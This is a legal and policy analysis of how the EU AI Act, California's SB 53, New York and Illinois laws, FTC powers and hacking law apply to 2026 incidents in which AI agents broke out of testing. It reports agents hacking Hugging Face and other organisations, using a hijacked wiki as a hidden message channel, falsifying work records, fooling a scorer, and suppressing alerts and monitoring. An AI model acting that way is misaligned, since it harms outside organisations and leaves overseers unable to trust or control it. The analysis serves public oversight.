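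A company that loses control of a server has suffered some harm to its property, and cleaning up costs money. Whether that harm was "serious" would depend on the cleanup costs, which nobody has published.

The duty to report is much easier to establish under the Commission's guidelines, where it also covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks. On this reading, OpenAI would have to report the attack even if no one was injured and nothing was damaged, because it was a cybersecurity breach carried out by the model.

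OpenAI could reply that the phrase is about protecting models from theft, not about what models do to other people's servers. The guidelines partly support this narrow reading, because they justify the rule by the duty to secure the model. But they also justify it by the duty to reduce systemic risks, which include cyber offence. Even under the narrow reading, OpenAI may have had a reportable breach, because its agents also took administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters. That would be reportable if the cluster counts as the model's physical infrastructure.

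The bigger weakness is that the guidelines do not bind developers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a company could tell the court that the Commission had added a fifth result to a list of four. Based on the text alone, the company would probably have the better argument. The Commission would answer that a definition written for finished products needs some adjustment to fit models, but it has not yet made that argument in detail. Its draft guidance explains serious incidents only for high-risk AI systems (European Commission, 2025), and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* confirms that the guidance does not address general-purpose models.

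OpenAI can hardly object that cybersecurity breaches never need reporting, because it signed the Code, which sets a deadline for reporting them. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The Code's deadlines include five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

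The Commission has tried to make reporting less frightening. When it published its template for reports, it made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer may still worry that a candid report will lead to an investigation.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

All of this assumes that the Act applied to the models. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of its business, whether or not customers pay. The European Commission tells companies that research and development before release is not subject to the Act. OpenAI attributed most of the attack to a research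 model it had never released.

Other parts of the Act, and the guidelines, suggest that the rules also cover what happens before a model's release. *Recital 115* applies the reporting duty to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and the developer should assess risks continuously from then on. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise before training has finished.

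The two sets of provisions can be reconciled, but not in a way that helps the Commission much. Perhaps the Act covers the whole of a model's development, but only if the developer sells the model. A company would then have the fewest duties for the models it keeps to itself, including any it considers too dangerous to release.

The Commission could overcome this difficulty in two ways. First, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was launching that model to the public at about the same time. If it was already available in the EU, further testing was no longer research "before" release. Second, under the guidelines, everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run counts as a single model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a commercial one, the Commission could argue that the research model was already on the market in another form. Investigators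 would need OpenAI's training records to determine whether the two models shared a run.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research. The argument that it does would be more convincing for a model that OpenAI later sold than for one it never intended to sell.

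The dates may also complicate enforcement. The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the attack ended. The Commission says in its guidelines that from that date it will fine developers that are not fully compliant. That wording more clearly covers a failure to report that continued into August than a containment failure that ended in July.

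If the research exemption covers the Hugging Face incident, the Act regulates the public version of OpenAI's software but not the version that did the damage. OpenAI's own tests suggest that the public version is far less likely to attack anything.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). If these don't resolve its concerns, it has three main powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence: it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the worst cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding instead of issuing an order.

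The European Commission's power to test models is unusually broad. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity, so that it doesn't learn what the tests are.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is the closest EU equivalent of the American directive against Fable 5, and a developer might find it just as disruptive. But the Commission would need both an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the Act. The American directive to Anthropic cited a danger but alleged no breach of any rule.

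The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with other firms' secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. The Commission must act within five years of the conduct, but each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases.

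The AI Office has few staff to carry out these procedures. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the total working on AI safety at 40. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament from different parties warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

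The Scientific Panel adds expertise, but most of its members have jobs elsewhere. The office also lacks an intelligence agency's knowledge of what attackers are doing, because the member states control their own intelligence services. In the months before August, the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office has since been able to compel access, but 36 people would still have to test the models or find independent experts who could.

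### The enforcement record

The Commission's new powers began on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

By early October the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission did not name the recipients, and not every developer received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape. The others concerned outside evaluation and how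 companies monitor the use of their models.

The first known incident report under the new powers came from OpenAI in September and concerned a different case. Outside researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the discovery on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. The Commission then confirmed that it had received a report but would not say when. The date matters because the takeover happened in the spring and OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

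The wiki case also shows how unclear the reporting duty is when a model misbehaves harmlessly. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed because it thought the law required it or because the story was already in the news. A reporting duty also achieves little if the company hasn't noticed the incident. The AI Office has opened a confidential whistleblower channel, which could help when employees know of something their company hasn't disclosed, but it couldn't have helped with the wiki before someone at OpenAI knew about it.

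The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records that the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic's case involved a Claude model that reached three organisations during testing. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

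On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. Its sources expected the cases to open in December or possibly January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, and Stanciuc had nothing further to report on 6 December. So the AI Office has used its new powers to request information, but it has not opened proceedings, published any findings against a developer or fined one.

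Even if the Commission opened both cases this month, it probably wouldn't impose fines soon. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against several other platforms, but fined none of them in the first year. A developer could also challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which might have to decide whether the research exemption covers a model that breaks into someone else's computers.

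## California, New York and Illinois: laws that count deaths and dollars

Three US states have put binding safety duties on frontier developers, while Congress has not. States cannot run export controls or set classified tests, but they can regulate companies under the police power, the general authority to protect residents' health and safety that also lets them license doctors and inspect restaurants. California's legislators accordingly placed SB 53 in the state's Business and Professions Code, and New York's placed the RAISE Act in the General Business Law. Both laws address mass death and AI that escapes human control, but legally they are business regulations.

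State Senator Scott Wiener first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of California's members of Congress opposed it and called its underlying concerns "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

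Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

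### Which models and which dangers count

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later refinement by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. A California State Assembly committee had earlier set that threshold at $100 million to spare start-ups, so the final law exempts more companies from these duties.

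A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
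- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars.

For hacking, SB 53 mostly covers models that act on their own, because its definition requires "no meaningful human oversight." That excludes much of what worries the NSA. If a criminal jailbroke a model and directed it step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human would have been supervising it, so the attack might fall outside the definition even if it cost $2 billion.

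The law also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer whose model explained how to grow a dangerous pathogen could not defend itself by showing that rival models would explain it too. Anthropic made that kind of argument about hacking when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risk, and to follow it. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. The framework has to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The law is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, whose application to unreleased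 models is uncertain.

### The four critical safety incidents

A frontier developer must report four kinds of event to the state:

1. Someone or something gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
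4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

If a model copied its weights to a server abroad and hurt nobody, the copying alone would not be reportable. But the press release Wiener's office issued to promote the bill listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the reportable events and did not mention that anyone had to be hurt.

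Only the deception clause can apply before any harm has occurred. The model must have deceived its developer, so lying to a customer, an outside auditor or the state does not count. The deception must also serve to subvert controls or monitoring, which rules out inventing a citation or pretending to have finished a task. The clause sensibly excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", because otherwise a company that tested its models for dishonesty would have to report every test that found it.

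The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. The law does not specify what the increase is measured against, or how to estimate the effect of one deception on the chance of 50 deaths. The developer makes the first judgement and has an interest in a low estimate. Any rule of this kind will also miss the most successful deceptions, because the developer never discovers them.

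### Deadlines, confidentiality and fines

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents.

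The public will not see the reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, along with summaries about internal models and reports from whistleblowers. The state may pass incident reports to the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security. From January 2027 the emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. Only a few companies are large enough for the law to cover, so a useful description of an incident might well identify the company, and the office may have to be vague.

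Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Legislators may struggle to find out while the main evidence is confidential.

Employees who work on these risks have some protection if they report concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to wait for an injury, so they may lawfully report something that the company has no duty to report.

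Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a developer is at least fifteen times as high. The California penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to report, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaking its own safety framework. The law creates no new liability for harm a model causes.

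### Where New York and Illinois differ

Legislators in New York and Illinois copied California's compute threshold, its casualty and damage figures, and all four of its kinds of incident. The details below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version before final passage.

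| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
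| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The shorter, 72-hour deadline could matter a good deal. OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. But the deadline would have applied only if the breach had qualified as a critical safety incident, and it might not have, because nobody was hurt.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with sensitive passages removed. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has done what the law and the developer's own framework require. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, although the auditor must also assess its internal controls.

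New York's most useful addition may be the new office's power to write rules, including additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps ask for information about escapes that injure nobody without needing a new law. California's law has no equivalent. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year. But the law limits those recommendations to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, which leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold, but the legislature would have to enact it.

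### Did any of the 2026 incidents qualify?

Fischer and Presta, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, went further about the Hugging Face attack, telling the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

SB 53 may not have covered the attack. If training OpenAI's models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they were not frontier models under the law. An Anthropic co-founder has suggested that this threshold left the incident unregulated.

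- **Weights.** OpenAI has not reported that any agent copied or altered a model's weights, and nobody was injured.
- **Catastrophe.** The agents' behaviour matches the definition closely, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or a billion dollars.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents for several days, but again nobody was injured.
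- **Deception.** This clause could apply, because some of the agents falsified the records of their own work.

The agents' attempts to fool an automated scorer could count as subverting OpenAI's monitoring, because the company used the scorer and the records to check its models' work. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the agents weren't trying to fool its security staff.

The law's exclusion for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running.

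The remaining issue is whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and a court could rule either way. The agents had attacked an outside company together, which suggests a greater danger than most people had assumed. But the falsification was small in scale, and much of the danger came from the hacking itself. Snow gave his answer before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known how much the agents had falsified. The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company, which is true but does not address the deception clause.

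OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its monitoring, which makes this case a closer match in one respect. Nobody has reported stolen weights, injuries or large losses, so only the deception clause could apply. By OpenAI's account, the agents took routine instructions as permission. An agent that openly weakens monitoring because it thinks it has permission has not used a deceptive technique. One agent did falsely deny what it had done, and that would count if the lie helped keep the monitoring weak. Someone would still have to show that the risk of a catastrophe had risen, and the public knows too little about what the monitoring guarded against to tell whether it had.

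Fischer and Presta's claim that no incident has clearly met the definition therefore holds, largely because of the word "clearly". Without it, the claim would be an overstatement. In both of OpenAI's cases, a cautious company could have decided to report, but one that preferred not to would have had a respectable legal argument.

Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, because the bill defined a reportable incident as one that increased the risk of a critical harm, and its list of causes included a model acting on its own. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. In August 2026, after the attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had also opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). California had not strengthened the law by November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi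 et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying it out, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things the state needed to secure.

For now, California may find it easier to show that a company broke its own published commitments than to show that an event meets the legal definition of an incident. If OpenAI's published framework committed it to monitoring its internal tests, running the hacking test without the monitor would be a violation even though nobody was hurt. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has made a similar complaint about OpenAI's Astra models, saying the company committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). But a company can avoid trouble by promising less, although it must publish its reasons for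 any material change to its framework. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

### The contest with Washington

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft federal legislation that would preempt, or override, such laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026.

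In a March framework for Congress, the White House (2026) argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "inherently interstate" and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". The argument has some merit, since a model trained in one state serves customers in all fifty, and state officials generally can't see intelligence about which capabilities foreign governments are seeking. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, say they don't regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks federal regulation would be better.

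The states reply that Washington has claimed authority over the subject without regulating it. A statement quoted in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the New York and California laws as a common benchmark "as the federal government lags behind". Alabama's Republican attorney general, Steve Marshall, made the same complaint when he opened his own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, saying that "states have to act to protect their consumers", according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026).

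On reporting, the states have the better argument. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and no federal law clearly requires a developer to report an escape, so a state reporting duty does not conflict with a federal one. California can also pass its reports to Washington. Three state agencies will hold sensitive accounts of how models escape, which foreign spies may try to steal. The federal government could reasonably object to this, but the risk would justify better security or a single federal recipient rather than an end to reporting.

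The administration also complains of a patchwork of conflicting rules, but the similarity of the three laws weakens this objection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, since developers offer their models everywhere. SB 53 also limits conflict within California by overriding any city or county rules on the same subject.

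Without action by Congress, existing case law gives the administration limited help. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, but it did so because Congress had already given the president control over sanctions on that country. In 2023 the Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

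Congress could settle the matter by statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have circulated a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June, includes a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models. The draft keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Licensed private auditors would also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which goes further than Illinois's audits.

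The draft's definition of a critical safety incident is much broader than the states'. It covers any unauthorised access to a model's weights, any loss of control of a model and any failure of its "risk-mitigation measures", whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly qualify, and the weakened monitoring probably would too, even though the draft has no deception clause. The jailbreak of Fable 5 would also qualify, as would a great many trivial jailbreaks, because the draft sets no minimum severity for a failed safeguard. A reporting duty based on this definition would need such a minimum, or officials would receive more reports than they could read.

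California's emergency office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict and is intended to address catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses the federal standard is still accountable to California for meeting it. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

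The federal standard can be a law or a guidance document, so a state could make voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that chose to follow it. The practices for rogue agents that NIST, CISA and the NSA published in October cover reporting, and might qualify if their reporting standard were as strict as California's.

By the end of November, Congress had not enacted the draft or any other law overriding the three states' rules. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that American reporting requirements still come largely from the states. The New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

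## Consumer protection, liability and criminal law

California's emergency office had concluded that SB 53 did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November 2026 under a general ban on unfair business practices and a nuisance provision from 1872. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had used its general powers to demand documents about AI safety incidents. Neither Bonta nor the FTC had to show that a model was at the frontier or that anything threatened national security.

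### How an escaped agent becomes a consumer matter

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

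Deception is the easier theory to apply to an escaped agent. If a developer tells customers that it tests its models in sealed environments under constant watch, and some agents then escape unnoticed, the FTC could accuse the developer of making a false assurance and cite the escape as evidence. It would not have to prove that anyone wanted the agents to hack. The same theory could give some legal force to voluntary promises, such as those in September's White House accord, because a company that advertises a commitment and ignores it may be misleading its customers.

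The unfairness theory has a precedent in ordinary data security. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel chain's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' card details. The FTC sued Wyndham over its poor defences, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that weak cybersecurity could be an unfair practice, and that the hackers' crime did not excuse the company.

OpenAI's position is different because the people affected by the attack were mostly not its customers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Section 5 protects consumers in general, so the FTC could probably count injuries to Hugging Face's users, but it might struggle to show that those injuries were substantial. It could instead argue that the testing was likely to cause much worse harm. OpenAI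 would answer that testing models for hacking ability makes the public safer, which is true but doesn't explain why OpenAI left its monitor off.

### The FTC's subpoenas

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency can issue before filing a case. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, which would require comparing what the companies told the public with what they knew.

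On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It has warned them that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expects a disproportionate share of government scrutiny.

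The warning about design changes is plausible, because in 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos. The agency has less power to punish. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. A company can also ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow an investigative demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court to enforce it.

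The inquiry is a market measure, but FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who is in charge of it, also has a role in the administration's wider AI policy as co-chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force. Curi reports that in early October the group responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that all companies must immediately report and remedy incidents. A presidential task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, but a company deciding whether to cooperate will know that one of the group's leaders also runs an agency that can subpoena it.

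### California v. OpenAI

Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. Alabama had issued one in August, and a coalition that included Iowa's attorney general argued that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products' safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to their states".

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It cites two laws, which support different arguments.

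The first is the Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while it was removing safeguards and missing signs that agents had already escaped. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, so California need not find a customer who relied on the assurance and lost money. The law also has no exemption for research. A company's testing is part of its business even if it never sells the model, so California avoids the problem that may defeat the European Commission.

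The second law, section 3494 of the Civil Code, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, something that interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. A typical example is a factory that pollutes a neighbourhood's air. Bonta argues that the way OpenAI tests models endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the state's fears for "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions". A security agency would have much the same concerns, but at his press conference Bonta compared OpenAI's models to a car or a toy.

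California has used nuisance law successfully against a widespread danger. In 2017 a state appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was poisonous. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law should not replace product regulation. OpenAI could also argue that it has already removed the danger by improving its isolation and monitoring. Bonta's best reply is the company's October disclosure that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

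California wants court orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance. It also wants the defendants to return improperly obtained money, give up profits from the alleged violations, and each pay $2,500 for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalties would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted each misleading statement to a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million, based on that kind of count, against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh.

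In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that he alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

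OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. Google's and Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations. That could be a reason to sue those companies too, but it isn't much of a defence, particularly to a claim about OpenAI's own statements. The reports are more relevant, because they make it harder to portray the company as secretive about the July attack, though not about the incidents it has not described.

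### A suit to stop frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits made a much more drastic request to the same San Francisco court. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Their evidence includes AI cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity.

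The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. No defendant had filed a response by the next day, and no court had ruled.

The nonprofits have a harder case than Bonta. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court made this somewhat easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that a medical association could sue because it had diverted staff time to fighting an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to make a similar argument about AI.

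Even if they can, they are asking one trial judge to decide whether five companies should continue their main line of research. California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of economic policy because they think legislators should settle them, and this case looks like a strong candidate for refusal. A narrower order, such as one requiring the companies to contain their test agents, would have a better chance and would resemble what California is already seeking from OpenAI.

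Florida's attorney general and several other states have filed suits alleging that ChatGPT harms children and deceives its users. Governments have continued to treat this kind of failure as a market issue rather than a national security matter.

### Whose intention counts?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Its central offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Some other offences cover damage caused recklessly or even accidentally, but the unauthorised access must still be intentional. A person who is merely careless about whether a program will break into someone's computer therefore does not commit these offences.

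The Justice Department's policy, quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant was "aware of the facts that made the defendant's access unauthorized". The agents themselves seem to come closest to meeting this test, since one of them noted that its commands would be unauthorised and then ran them. Such a note from a human hacker would help prosecutors prove awareness, but they cannot charge a model with a crime because it is not a legal person.

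The people who can be charged appear to lack the required intention. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack the targets in a test but, as KQED observed, did not tell them to break into another company. A corporation's guilty intention normally comes from its employees, so if no employee intended the access, it is hard to attribute that intention to OpenAI.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The law can hold a company responsible for a crime an employee commits in the course of the job, but it has no equivalent rule for software.

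Lawyers disagree about whether repeated incidents change this. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, told CyberScoop that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, and that any incident after the third or fourth would be at least "knowing". Leonard Bailey, who formerly led cybersecurity work in the Justice Department's computer-crime unit, would not turn to the current Act for these cases.

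Bailey's view seems more convincing. A haulage company with a thousand lorries knows that some of its drivers will crash this year, but it doesn't intend the crashes. Kajunju's point better supports a finding of recklessness or negligence, though it could support one of intention if a company noticed agents attacking a particular outside system and let them continue because the results were useful.

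Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 avoids the difficulty because it directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to hack. A criminal who jailbreaks a model and uses it as a tool to attack a hospital intends to break into the hospital's computers. The section is useful against criminals who exploit a safeguard failure, at least when American police can reach them. It does nothing about misaligned conduct, where there is no person to prosecute.

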